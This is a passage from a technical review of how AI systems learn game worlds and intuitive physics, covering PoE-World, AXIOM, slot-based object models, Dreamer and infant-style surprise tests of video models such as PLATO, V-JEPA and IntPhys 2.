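Baba Is You and BabyAI take place on grids, but in most Atari games objects move more smoothly and less predictably. A single program that describes such a game is hard to write, so in *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write hundreds of small ones. One might predict that a player who touches a skull will die, and another might predict that pressing left will give a player on a platform a speed of −2.

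PoE-World combines the programs by multiplying their predictions:

p ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × …

Here p₁ is the probability that the first program assigns to a particular outcome. The system adjusts the weight θ₁ so that the combined predictions fit what it has observed.

Suppose the player's next speed can be −2, 0 or 2. One program gives these speeds probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, because the player pressed left. Another, with twice the weight, gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, because a wall is in the way. The combined prediction gives a probability of about 0.88 to a speed of 0 and 0.11 to −2. A program that does not apply to the situation gives every speed the same probability, so it does not affect the result.

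PoE-World learned each game from a demonstration lasting less than a minute and at most 3,000 further steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, one of the hardest Atari games, it collected a key worth 100 points, both in the original game and in a rearranged version with extra enemies and ladders. PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, scored nothing on either version after 20 million steps. In Pong, PoE-World lost by about 12 points on average. PPO lost by 21 after 100,000 steps but won by 17 after 20 million.

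PoE-World did not have to learn to find the objects on the screen either, because separate software did this. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to correct that software by hand for each game, so they tested only two.

### Reasoning models without a written theory

The language models in these systems already contain a lot of knowledge about games, so they may not need a separate program to represent the rules. Botos and colleagues tested this on 12 of the games from the brain-imaging study. They used eight reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. At each step, a model received the colours and positions of the objects as text, and its own earlier reasoning. It also had a general description of how grid games work, but no list of possible rules and no simulator.

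The best of these models, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 65% of the levels, and the weakest solved 11%. People solved 75%, EMPA 64% and DDQN 28%. Seven of the eight language models were also closer to people than EMPA was in the number of steps they took to first win a level. EfficientZero V2, which had done well on the two-hour Atari benchmark, was about as far from people as DDQN was.

A language model can match EMPA on these games without a hand-written theory language, probably because it learned much of the necessary structure in pretraining. The researchers could not check what its training data contained about such games. Like EMPA, the model was given the objects and did not have to identify them in the image, so the result does not show that it could have learned as quickly from the screen.

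When winning a level again, the language models were less efficient than people and EMPA. People took a median of 32 steps and EMPA 34, while the language models took between 45 and 88. Some of the Qwen models repeated their first winning route, including its detours, even when they had described a shorter one in their reasoning.

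## AXIOM: learning games from pixels with built-in objects

AXIOM (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025), a program from the Canadian company VERSES, receives only the pixels on the screen and has to find the objects itself, whereas EMPA was given a list of objects. AXIOM has built-in assumptions that a scene consists of separate objects, that these move in simple ways and that they rarely affect one another. It has to learn which objects a game contains, how they move and what happens when they interact.

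AXIOM has no neural network. It consists of four mixture models, which are statistical models that sort observations into clusters.

### From pixels to motion rules

The slot mixture model finds the objects. It describes each pixel by its colour and position, and represents the picture with up to 32 "slots". Each slot is a blob with a position, colour, width and height, and the model assigns each pixel to the slot that fits it best. Yellow pixels that lie close together therefore tend to end up as one object. AXIOM also records each object's velocity and how long it has been out of sight, so that it can learn when objects reappear.

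The identity mixture model then assigns each object a type based on its colour and size. Two red squares of the same size belong to the same type, so AXIOM applies whatever it learns about one to the other.

Next, the transition mixture model predicts motion. It holds a library of up to 500 rules, all of the form

xₜ = D xₜ₋₁ + b + noise

where xₜ is the list of numbers that describes an object at time t, the matrix D determines how the new numbers depend on the old ones, and b is a list of constants. All objects share the library, so a rule for falling that AXIOM learned from one piece of fruit will do for the next.

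Take a ball with height y and vertical velocity v, in a game without gravity. It needs two rules:

- Free flight: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ₋₁ and vₜ = vₜ₋₁
- Bounce: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − vₜ₋₁ and vₜ = −vₜ₋₁

Both have the required form, with b equal to zero. With gravity, b would subtract a fixed amount from the velocity at every step. Suppose the ball is coming down towards a paddle at height 0.

| Time | Height | Velocity | Rule for the next step |
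|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | −3 | Free flight |
| 2 | 4 | −3 | Free flight |
| 3 | 1 | −3 | Bounce |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | Free flight |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | Free flight |

If AXIOM applied the free-flight rule at time 3, it would predict a height of −2, on the far side of the paddle. Nothing in the library rules this out, so AXIOM has to learn from experience that a paddle is solid. It does start with rough counterparts of two of Spelke's principles, cohesion and contact.

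The recurrent mixture model selects a motion rule for each moving object based on the object's type, position and velocity, the type and distance of the nearest object, and the player's last action. Each cluster in the model groups similar situations with the motion rule and reward that followed them. At time 3 the ball is close to a paddle, which matches a cluster of situations that were followed by a bounce, so AXIOM predicts a bounce. In the same way, it can predict the loss of a point when the ball gets past the paddle.

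### Adding, merging and exploring

All four models grow in the same way. When AXIOM observes something new, it calculates how well each existing cluster or rule explains it. If even the best explanation is too improbable, AXIOM adds a new cluster or rule. The first time the ball bounces, for example, the free-flight rule predicts the wrong height, so AXIOM adds a new motion rule after this single event.

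If AXIOM only added clusters, it would end up with many that each covered a single event. It records position, among other things, so missing the ball on the left of the screen and missing it on the right may produce separate clusters. Every 500 frames, AXIOM compares up to 2,000 of the recurrent model's clusters and tries merging the most similar pairs. It keeps a merger if this doesn't worsen its predictions of the reward and the next motion rule. Once it has merged several misses, it predicts that it will lose a point if the ball is missed anywhere along the bottom edge. AXIOM has to learn which experiences apply in other places, whereas the object program on the 8 × 8 grid assumed from the start that a command has the same effect everywhere.

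To choose actions, AXIOM uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which perception, planning and action all serve a single goal, roughly that of reducing surprise. AXIOM imagines 512 sequences of 32 actions and scores each one:

score = expected reward + w × expected information gain

The information gain is how much the outcome would change what AXIOM believes about the recurrent model's clusters. After taking the first action of the best sequence, it plans again. (The full calculation also gives less weight to later steps.)

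Suppose one plan has an expected reward of 2.2 points and an information gain of 0, while another has an expected reward of 2 points and an information gain of 5. With w set to 0.1, as in the experiments, the first plan scores 2.2 and the second scores 2.5, so AXIOM chooses the second. Once the second plan's information gain has dropped to 1, it scores only 2.1, and AXIOM chooses the first.

According to *JAXbounce* (2026), a paper that introduces another test for such programs, exploration follows from the objective of active inference and does not have to be added separately. In AXIOM, however, the researchers still had to choose w, and the results suggest this choice matters.

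### Ten games in 10,000 steps

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten arcade-style games they made with the help of a language model. Players get 10,000 steps per game, or about 12 minutes of play. The researchers compared AXIOM with two deep reinforcement learning agents, BBF and Google DeepMind's DreamerV3. DreamerV3 has a world model without built-in objects. It learns a compressed description of the whole screen, predicts how it will change and practises in imagined games.

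The table gives the average total score over ten runs. The last two columns are for versions of AXIOM that lack one component.

| Game and task | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | No merging | No information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate: fly between pipes | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 |
| Bounce: play Pong | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross: cross a busy road | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 |
| Drive: avoid other cars | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 |
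| Explode: catch bombs | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 |
| Fruits: catch fruit, avoid rocks | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 | 200 |
| Gold: collect coins, avoid dogs | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
| Hunt: collect items, avoid obstacles | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
| Impact: break bricks with a ball | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 | 181 |
| Jump: leap over obstacles | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 | −43 |

AXIOM did much better than both neural networks at Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt, where the player collects or catches things. It came last on Cross and Drive in the results Heins and colleagues report, although they write that it matched or beat both networks in every game. Its lead over DreamerV3 on Impact is small compared with the variation between runs.

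AXIOM sometimes kept its advantage when the researchers trained BBF and DreamerV3 for 100,000 steps on two of the games, Hunt and Gold. On Hunt, BBF reached about the same level as AXIOM had after 10,000 steps, and DreamerV3 made no measurable progress. On Gold, both networks improved but levelled off below AXIOM.

Merging mattered most in Gold and Hunt, where the player can move around the whole screen. Without it, AXIOM's score fell by about three-quarters in both games, presumably because it had to learn about coins and obstacles again in each new place.

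The information-gain term, which makes AXIOM look for information, was less useful. Without it, AXIOM's average score rose in eight of the ten games, although many of these differences were small. With the term, AXIOM deliberately runs into harmful things several times, because it learns a lot from the first collisions. On Cross, the version without the term got the best score of all because it stopped trying to cross the road after a few collisions. A high score on this game is therefore poor evidence that a program has learned to play it.

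Heins and colleagues also tried setting by hand the distance at which objects start to affect each other. This extra built-in knowledge again helped, raising the average score in nine of the ten games, but it meant more work for the designers, who had to tune the distance to the game.

As with EMPA, the researchers did not test a version of AXIOM without built-in objects, so the results can't show how much the objects contribute. AXIOM also received full frames of 210 × 160 pixels, while the networks received frames shrunk to 84 × 84 or 96 × 96, as in their published versions. The shrinking may have made small objects harder for the networks to detect.

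### Computing time and changes of appearance

AXIOM used between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, depending on the game, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model took an average of 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3.

Planning took AXIOM much longer than updating. Heins and colleagues say that 10,000 steps took about half an hour with AXIOM or BBF and two and a half hours with DreamerV3. But they also report a planning time of 534 milliseconds per step for AXIOM with 512 action sequences, which would come to about an hour and a half over 10,000 steps. They found that 64 or 128 sequences worked nearly as well, so using fewer could save much of this time.

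AXIOM's explicit description of objects also makes its mistakes easier to understand. Halfway through some runs, the researchers changed the squares into circles and triangles. AXIOM kept playing well because it still assigned the objects to the right types. When they changed the colours instead, its score often dropped temporarily. In Explode, AXIOM added new types for the recoloured player and bomb, and assigned the bomber, which was now yellow, to the player's old type. AXIOM relies on an object's appearance to identify its type, whereas the infants in Spelke's studies make little use of appearance.

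When the researchers made AXIOM ignore colour in assigning types, the drop in Explode disappeared. This did not help in Hunt or Fruits, where some good and bad objects have the same shape. DreamerV3 also handled new shapes well, and its performance sometimes dropped temporarily after a change of colour. Neither change affected BBF, perhaps because it had learned too little by then for its performance to fall much.

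### Games made to fit the assumptions

*AXIOM*, a VERSES company article about the program, lists the rules its developers followed in designing the games. Every object is a single-coloured shape that moves in straight segments. Objects affect each other only on contact or at short range, with at most one such event per frame, and any reward arrives in the same step as the event that caused it. The developers built almost exactly these assumptions into AXIOM, and the article acknowledges that AXIOM's success "stems precisely from this alignment".

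Gameworld 10k therefore tests AXIOM in games where its built-in assumptions are right. The results show that correct assumptions can greatly reduce the experience needed to learn, as they did for the dot on the grid, but not how often AXIOM's assumptions hold elsewhere. For example, AXIOM would probably split a character with a red hat and blue trousers into two objects. VERSES proposed a second layer that would group coloured parts into whole objects, and demonstrated the idea on a version of Explode. It also suggested replacing AXIOM's fixed assumptions with soft biases.

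Atari games would have been a harder test, since other people designed them. VERSES's *Achieving Human-Level Atari Gameplay with Object-Centric Priors and Active Inference* set the goal of matching people at Atari games after 10,000 frames. It reported nearly perfect play at Pong, although the results varied considerably from run to run. In the AXIOM paper, Heins and colleagues tested no Atari games and left them for future work. VERSES gives some fair reasons for making new games. It can change their rules and appearance freely, while some Atari games have quirks that have nothing to do with learning about objects, such as a Pong ball that periodically vanishes. But a general learner would have to cope with such quirks. The AXIOM paper also gives no human scores, so it cannot show that AXIOM learns as quickly as people do.

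An outside firm, Soothsayer Analytics, repeated the comparison with DreamerV3. Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal (2025) call this an independent validation in *Verses' AXIOM*, although the report lists Agrawal as a research assistant at VERSES. Their scores closely match the original ones. DreamerV3 again did better than AXIOM on Cross and Drive, and this time also on Impact (204 against 188). The rerun makes a simple reporting error unlikely, but it does not address the main doubt because it used the same ten games.

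VERSES had a commercial reason to present the results favourably. In a June 2025 press release, the company claimed that AXIOM "learns 39 times faster" than DreamerV3 (VERSES, 2025). In the rerun, AXIOM's average time per step was a little under half of DreamerV3's, so most of the claimed speedup would have to come from needing fewer steps. According to the company's non-technical summary, AXIOM reached competence in 3,175 steps and DreamerV3 in 24,207, about eight times as many. VERSES also gives average scores, on a common scale, of 0.77 for AXIOM and 0.48 for DreamerV3, but these averages don't show that AXIOM lost some games.

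The approach has had some influence on later research. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) uses AXIOM as an example of planning from pixels, in what it calls simplified Atari-style games. But Gameworld 10k has not become a standard test, and in October 2026 *JAXbounce* still described the lack of a shared benchmark as the main obstacle for active inference with continuous quantities such as position. AXIOM's developer, VERSES (2026), had announced that June that it was discontinuing its AI operations. This says little about whether the method works, but it makes further tests by the original team less likely.

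### Learning what counts as an object

AXIOM's designers decided in advance that an object is a blob of one colour. Other researchers have tried to let a neural network learn which parts of a picture belong together. The best-known method is slot attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020. Like AXIOM, it makes slots compete to explain those parts, and Heins and colleagues note that the two calculations are closely related. The main difference is that slot attention's network learns which features to use, so an object could in principle have several colours.

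*More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) describes how this works in a system that learns to control a robot arm by imitation. The network divides each camera image into 196 patches and uses seven slots to describe them. It must assign each patch mainly to one slot, so no slot can cover the whole scene. In one image, one slot covered 122 patches of table, while smaller ones covered the cube and the place where it had to go. This should make the robot less likely to rely on accidental features of its training scenes, such as a cube always appearing against the same background.

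Ordinary photographs are harder to divide into objects. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) reports that when networks learn from scratch both to divide natural images and to describe the parts, their divisions do not match the objects. The methods that work well start with a network already trained on millions of images. So a system with slots may need less experience in the new task, but only after a lot of pretraining. Motion may help, since the network that learned from children's head-camera video could find objects by predicting which pixels would move together.

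Mistakes in learned slots also affect any program that plans with them. *Slot-MPC* (2026) uses slots to predict the effects of actions and choose among them, so its performance depends on how well the system divides the scene. If two blocks share a slot, for instance, the planner may be unable to represent moving one without the other. Slot-MPC also needs a picture of the goal and a record of the actions taken during training.

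Representing objects may help most when the picture is complicated. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces OC-STORM, which adds information about objects to the world model STORM. Many world models are trained to reproduce every pixel, so they can focus mostly on the background and neglect a small enemy that is about to kill the player. For OC-STORM, people mark the important objects in a few frames, and a pretrained vision model then supplies the information about them.

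The researchers tested OC-STORM on Atari and on boss fights in Hollow Knight, a modern game full of moving and distracting scenery. They allowed 100,000 samples, or about 3.1 hours of play, per boss. They thought Atari was too easy a test because its objects stand out so clearly from the background that DreamerV3 and STORM can predict the raw picture almost perfectly. If they are right, DreamerV3's poor results on the even plainer Gameworld games probably come more from the short training time or the way it learns to act than from an inability to represent the objects.

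### Have segmentation models solved the problem?

OC-STORM's use of a pretrained vision model fits an argument in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) that researchers have largely achieved the original goal of separating objects and should turn to what the separated objects are good for. General segmentation models, which outline the things in almost any picture, had become good enough that a program could cut out each object and describe it separately. This worked better than slot-based methods in tests of whether a classifier could ignore misleading backgrounds.

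This is persuasive to an engineer. A segmentation model could replace AXIOM's colour blobs and would have no trouble grouping a red hat and blue trousers into one object. Using one is less helpful for explaining how a learner could discover objects, because the best-known segmentation models were trained on a vast number of outlines that people had drawn or checked. Much of what they learned about what counts as an object therefore came from human judgment.

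Outlines are also only part of an object-based causal model. A segmentation model can show where the ball and the paddle are in one frame, but it does not predict that the ball will bounce. AXIOM uses its motion rules and recurrent model for that. The outlines may not suit the task either. A player in Gold needs each coin outlined separately, which would be unnecessary for someone stacking crates of coins.

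### World models without objects

World models without built-in objects have continued to improve. By spring 2025, one of them had nearly reached the professional's level on the usual summary score for the two-hour Atari benchmark. DreamerV3 scores lower on that benchmark, but Danijar Hafner and colleagues used it with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including Minecraft, where it learned to find diamonds without human demonstrations. That took 100 million training steps, 10,000 times as many as AXIOM gets in a Gameworld game.

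Its successor, Dreamer 4, appeared in September 2025. It learned Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then practised only inside its own world model, never in the real game. It obtained diamonds, but in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. Nobody had to specify what a tree or a pickaxe was. Heins and colleagues also name Minecraft as a goal for AXIOM, but they think they would first need a way to infer suitable starting assumptions from data.

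## Video models given infants' tests of physics

Dreamer 4's success at obtaining diamonds in Minecraft does not show whether its world model predicts that a hidden pickaxe still exists. Researchers test what a video model has learned about objects with a version of the infants' violation-of-expectation test. They show the model pairs of clips that match except that one shows something physically impossible. The model gets a pair right if its prediction error is larger for the impossible clip. Random guessing would get half the pairs right. Researchers often call the prediction error "surprise", although it is only the distance between what the model predicted and what happened.

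A moving ball is harder to predict than an empty stage, whether or not anything impossible happens to it. Ronan Riochet and colleagues controlled for this in IntPhys, a set of computer-generated clips they introduced in 2018. For example, in one clip a ball rolls behind a screen and is still there when the screen drops. In another, the stage is empty before and after. Swapping the endings gives two impossible clips, one in which a ball vanishes and one in which a ball appears from nowhere. Each impossible clip can then be paired with the possible clip that starts the same way. A model whose error depends only on how many balls are visible will have a higher error on the impossible clip in one pair, but not in the other.

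### PLATO, a network that receives its objects

*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) describes PLATO, a network built on the idea that a scene consists of objects. Botvinick and Battaglia, who had earlier been willing to build in that idea, worked on the network. PLATO receives each frame of a video with an outline of every object, along with information about which outlines belong to the same object from one frame to the next. It turns each object into a list of 16 numbers, then predicts the object's next list from its past and from the other objects around it.

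The researchers trained PLATO on computer-generated videos of things rolling, colliding and dropping into containers. The videos did not show the events in the test. For comparison, they trained a version that represented the whole scene with one list of 128 numbers, the same total PLATO uses for eight objects. The table shows how often each network had a larger error for the impossible clips.

| Principle | PLATO | Version without objects |
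|---|---|---|
| Objects follow unbroken paths | 89% | 71% |
| Moving objects do not change direction without cause | 73% | 69% |
| Hidden objects continue to exist | 68% | 51% |
| Objects do not pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Objects keep their properties, such as shape | 66% | 49% |

The version of PLATO without objects reliably beat chance only on the test of unbroken paths. Its score for changes of direction varied too much between training runs to show whether it beat chance. PLATO could not have passed by spotting one strange frame or a sudden jump, because the possible and impossible clips contained the same frames and the same pairs of neighbouring frames.

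Piloto and colleagues also tested PLATO, without further training, on clips made by another group. Some of these copied Baillargeon's rotating screen, with unfamiliar objects such as toy rabbits behind it. PLATO got 97% of the pairs right in one version of this test and 79% in another.

PLATO still did well after training on only 50,000 videos, which the researchers count as 28 hours of experience. (That is two seconds per video. They put the full set of 300,000 videos at 52 days, which is 15 seconds per video, and at that rate the smaller set would last 208 hours.)

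Only PLATO received the objects' outlines, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of computing with objects from the benefit of being given their locations. PLATO failed the tests before training, so the outlines alone are not enough to pass them.

In preliminary work, Piloto and colleagues also found that the object-based network had a much smaller advantage when the training videos resembled the test clips. They suggest that a bias towards objects stops a network from fitting the details of its training videos too closely. If so, a network that trains on a wide enough range of videos might not need the bias.

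### V-JEPA, a network without built-in objects

Researchers at Meta tested this possibility with V-JEPA, a network that learned from ordinary videos and received no outlines (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025, *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*). The researchers included Yann LeCun, who had debated Marcus about innateness in 2017.

V-JEPA is trained on video clips with large blocks missing. One part of the network, the encoder, turns video into a description made of numbers. Another part, the predictor, predicts the description of the missing blocks rather than their pixels. If a ball rolls past a tree, a network that predicts pixels has to predict the position of every leaf. V-JEPA can learn a description that omits the leaves and keeps the ball, because the ball's motion is easier to predict.

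A network could make this task trivial by describing every video in the same way. To help prevent this, V-JEPA takes its targets from a copy of the encoder that changes only slowly during training. In the test, it sees the first few frames of a clip and predicts the rest:

S = |p(e(past)) − e′(future)|

Here e is the encoder, p is the predictor and e′ is the slowly changing copy. S is the sum of the differences between the predicted description of the future and the description of what actually happened.

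The test depends on small differences in error. On IntPhys clips about hidden objects, the average error was about 0.56 for possible clips and only 0.008 higher for the impossible clips paired with them. Errors typically varied by about twice that amount from one possible clip to another. This variation makes a single clip much harder to judge, so the researchers mostly compared matched pairs.

V-JEPA got 98% of pairs right on IntPhys. It got 66% right on GRASP, another set of simulated clips, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses videos of real objects. The researchers then trained a somewhat smaller version five times and compared it with 20 untrained networks of the same design.

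| Test set | Principle | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Hidden objects persist | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys | Unbroken paths | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| IntPhys | Constant shape | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP | Hidden objects persist | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | Unbroken paths | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP | Unsupported objects fall off a platform | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP | Dropped objects fall | 74.9% | 55.3% |
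| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| InfLevel-lab | Hidden objects persist | 72.1% | 52.5% |

The untrained networks' scores show how well a network can do from quirks in the clips alone. V-JEPA did not clearly beat these networks on colour, solidity or collisions in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel-lab. The InfLevel-lab failures may be due to poor memory, because those tests show whether a container has a bottom in an earlier film, and V-JEPA can take in only a few seconds at a time.

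VideoMAEv2, a similar network that predicts pixels, did little better than untrained networks. Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answer questions about videos in words, also did little better. Garrido and colleagues conclude that the key is to predict an abstract description of the video rather than its pixels. The exact training task mattered less, since hiding scattered patches instead of large blocks lowered the IntPhys score by only about five points.

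The researchers also reduced the training video from about 15 years to 128 hours, and V-JEPA still got over 70% of pairs right for every principle in IntPhys. In both cases it processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, so it went through the smaller set about 2,000 times.

### Is core knowledge unnecessary?

Garrido and colleagues take these results to mean that a system can acquire intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge. Because V-JEPA was not given a concept of an object, its results are evidence about what engineers have to build into AI systems, but they are much weaker evidence about infants.

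Even if we accept every score, V-JEPA had learned only part of the core knowledge Spelke describes. It did well when an object vanished or changed shape, but scored near chance when one object passed through another or failed to move when hit. The last two tests involve solidity and contact, two of the main principles of the object system. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a learner may have to handle objects to understand how they interact.

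For most tests, the researchers also chose the number of past frames that gave each model its best score on each principle, which is help that infants don't get. Using the same number for every test lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly, so this choice does not explain its success.

### IntPhys 2

Several of the same researchers soon made a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). They used a video-game engine to create 1,416 clips with realistic lighting, detailed backgrounds and, in many cases, a moving camera. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that may have a brick in the way. It is physically possible for the ball to continue straight on only if there is no brick. The clips also hide objects for longer than earlier tests did.

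| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98% | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87% | 58% |
| Cosmos (Nvidia) | 85% | 49% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 56% |
| People | – | 96% |

Bordes and colleagues report each model's best result from several settings, so the scores overstate the models' performance. People judged each clip separately, which is harder than comparing a pair.

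V-JEPA's success on simple scenes (98%) did not carry over to realistic ones (54%), but the scores don't show why. The network may have forgotten the object during the longer wait, or the busy backgrounds may have hidden a very small difference in error. Camera movement is not the main cause, because the models also did badly when the camera stayed still.

Cosmos scored 85% on the older test, IntPhys, which poses a problem for the theory behind V-JEPA. Cosmos predicts a compressed version of the image, designed so that the image can be reconstructed from it, so Bordes and colleagues class it with the pixel-predicting models. Its score shows that a model can do well on IntPhys without predicting abstract representations.

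Meta's *Leaderboard* scores new entries on 344 held-out clips from IntPhys 2, whose answers Meta keeps private. People score 92% on these clips, while the best models in the original study, V-JEPA 2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both scored 56%. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, so its score is a poor guide to what the language models of late 2026 can do.

Garrido and colleagues had proposed training such networks on what infants see. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, training a V-JEPA network on the SAYCam head-camera recordings. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, while V-JEPA 2, trained on over a million hours of video, scored 52% in the same comparison. Su and colleagues suggest that a learner may also need information about its own movements. That may be true, but their experiment gives it little support, because the test can't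 be used to compare training methods when every network scores near chance.

### What makes the error go up?

Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) suspected that V-JEPA's good scores had little to do with physics. An object that jumps across the screen breaks a physical principle, but it also moves in a way that ordinary videos almost never show. To separate these explanations, the researchers altered the clips for their conference presentation, *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*. A clip flipped left to right is still physically possible. If it involves falling or momentum, it becomes impossible when flipped upside down or played backwards. All three changes preserve the basic statistics of the motion.

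The results depended on the test set. On GRASP, V-JEPA's error rose for upside-down and reversed clips but not for mirror images, as expected if the network had learned about gravity and inertia. On IntPhys, where V-JEPA had its best scores, the error rose for mirror images instead, which should not happen if the network had learned physics in general.

Sudden jumps cannot easily explain all of V-JEPA's success, though. In many IntPhys clips, the impossible event happens behind a screen, so no strange motion is visible. The largest V-JEPA still got over 99% of those pairs right on the private test set.

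*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on videos of a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening at the same height. The sphere then either stops at that height, which is possible only on the platform, or keeps falling, which is possible only through the opening. In both cases, V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was larger when the sphere stopped. That is the right result for the opening but the wrong one for the platform, as if the error depended on the sphere's motion and not on whether anything was in the way.

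Four-month-olds showed almost the reverse pattern, since they reacted to a ball passing through a shelf but not to one hanging in mid-air.

Hristov and colleagues also looked for a single error threshold that would separate possible from impossible clips across scenes. The best threshold from one set of scenes was right only 54% of the time on new ones, and it labelled every clip of a sphere resting on a solid platform as impossible. In another experiment, a still frame repeated for a whole clip usually produced a larger error than the original video. Comparing matched pairs of clips avoids some of these problems, but a robot meant to detect when something has gone wrong will not have a matching clip for comparison.

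Models that also take actions as input have similar difficulties. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a small model of this kind made larger errors when an object suddenly jumped to another place. When Hristov and colleagues tested the same model, its error rose if they gave it the wrong action, as a causal model's should, but it also rose if they only changed the colours.

### Where in the picture the error arises

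A network can get a pair right because its prediction error is high in a part of the picture that doesn't show the impossible event. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where the impossible event becomes visible in each clip from PLATO's test set and the original IntPhys, then compared the error there with the error over the whole picture.

One of their networks learned from BabyView, a collection of about 868 hours of head-camera video from infants and young children. Partway through its training, they tested it on 150 pairs of PLATO's clips, measuring its response both across the whole picture and only where the impossible event happened. It was right by both measures on 47 pairs and wrong by both on 60. On 19 pairs it was right only across the whole picture, so its apparent success came from somewhere other than the impossible event. On the other 24 it responded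 correctly to the event, but errors elsewhere in the picture hid this in the whole-picture measure.

On tests of unbroken paths, the network that Su and colleagues trained on SAYCam scored about 80% by the usual measure, but 54% when only the part of the video where the event took place was measured. The original V-JEPA's score rose from about 68% to 73% with the same change. The usual measure therefore made the network trained on video from a child's viewpoint look better than the one trained on far more video, even though the SAYCam network's responses were less relevant to the event.

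By the end of training, the BabyView network was still near chance on PLATO's clips and in the mid-50s on IntPhys. But it had seen only about 1% as many training clips, counting repeats, as the original V-JEPA. Aw and colleagues' network also learned more from children's video than V-JEPA 2 did. These failures may therefore reflect V-JEPA's design and training more than what is in an infant's view.

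### Does the network keep the hidden object?

Prediction error is only indirect evidence of whether a network represents a hidden object. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, examined V-JEPA 2's predictions directly. They made simple scenes in which a ball moves across a textured background. From a certain moment on, they removed the strip along the ball's path from the network's input, and the predictor filled in the missing strip. They then checked whether its prediction was closer to the encoder's representation of the scene with the ball or without it.

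In one version of V-JEPA 2, the prediction favoured the ball in 92% of scenes at first and in none of them about a quarter of a second later. The result was better when the ball had stopped moving, but the prediction still favoured it in only 41% of scenes on average. Copying the last visible view would have favoured the ball in at least 97% of scenes.

The network's encoder still had information about the hidden ball, but its predictor hardly used it. For three and a half seconds after a ball went into a closed box, a simple classifier could tell from the encoder's description of the box what was inside, and it was right at least 91% of the time. When the same kind of classifier was applied to the predictor's output, it found the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none later.

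The result depends on the conditions. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the rest of the picture, as in V-JEPA 2's original training, the same version kept track of a moving ball for about a second. The test also used very simple artificial scenes. Cosmos kept track of a ball in a stationary box for at least two seconds, but not of one in a moving box.

After only 3,000 more steps of training on balls in boxes, the predictor placed the ball in the box in every test scene, up to nearly three seconds after the box closed. The network didn't need a built-in concept of an object to learn this. But in the scenes without a box, it often kept predicting the ball during the gap, even when the end of the clip showed that the ball was gone.

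The practice also raised the IntPhys score from 84% to 93%. But practice without boxes raised it to about 94%, and practice with objects that jumped to a random place in every frame raised it to 89%. So a network can improve on IntPhys without learning that hidden objects persist. The largest version of V-JEPA 2 scored only 54% under the same rules, and Xie and Alanwar do not explain why.

### Video generators

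Video generators such as Google's and Nvidia's continue a scene by producing new frames. Most use diffusion, which turns random noise into a video step by step. LikePhys (2026), a benchmark by Jianhao Yuan and colleagues, adapts the infant test to these generators. It adds noise to a possible clip and a matching impossible one, and the generator passes if it is worse at removing the noise from the impossible clip. Larger generators tended to do better, but complicated motion remained difficult.

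In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three video diffusion models backwards, from a finished video towards noise, and trained a simple classifier to tell possible from impossible clips using each model's internal activity. On IntPhys and InfLevel, the classifier was right 81% of the time with the best diffusion model and 71% with a version of V-JEPA 2. It was right only 50% of the time with the compressed video that went into the diffusion models, so the information must have arisen during their processing. On IntPhys 2, accuracy fell to between about 55% and 68% for all the models.

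A classifier needs examples that people have labelled as possible or impossible, so its success does not show that a generator uses the same information when it makes a video. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Test*, therefore judged the generated videos themselves. They made 300 pairs of nearly identical pictures that should lead to opposite outcomes. In one pair, a box on a table is just short of the point where it will tip off in one picture and just past it in the other. Eleven generators continued each picture, and a generator passed a pair only if both of its videos ended correctly.

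The best generator, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, passed 18% of pairs, while random guessing would pass 25%. A generator can score below chance without getting physics backwards, because one that always shows the box falling passes no pairs. The generators showed the same outcome for both pictures in 72% of real-looking pairs and 89% of simulated ones.

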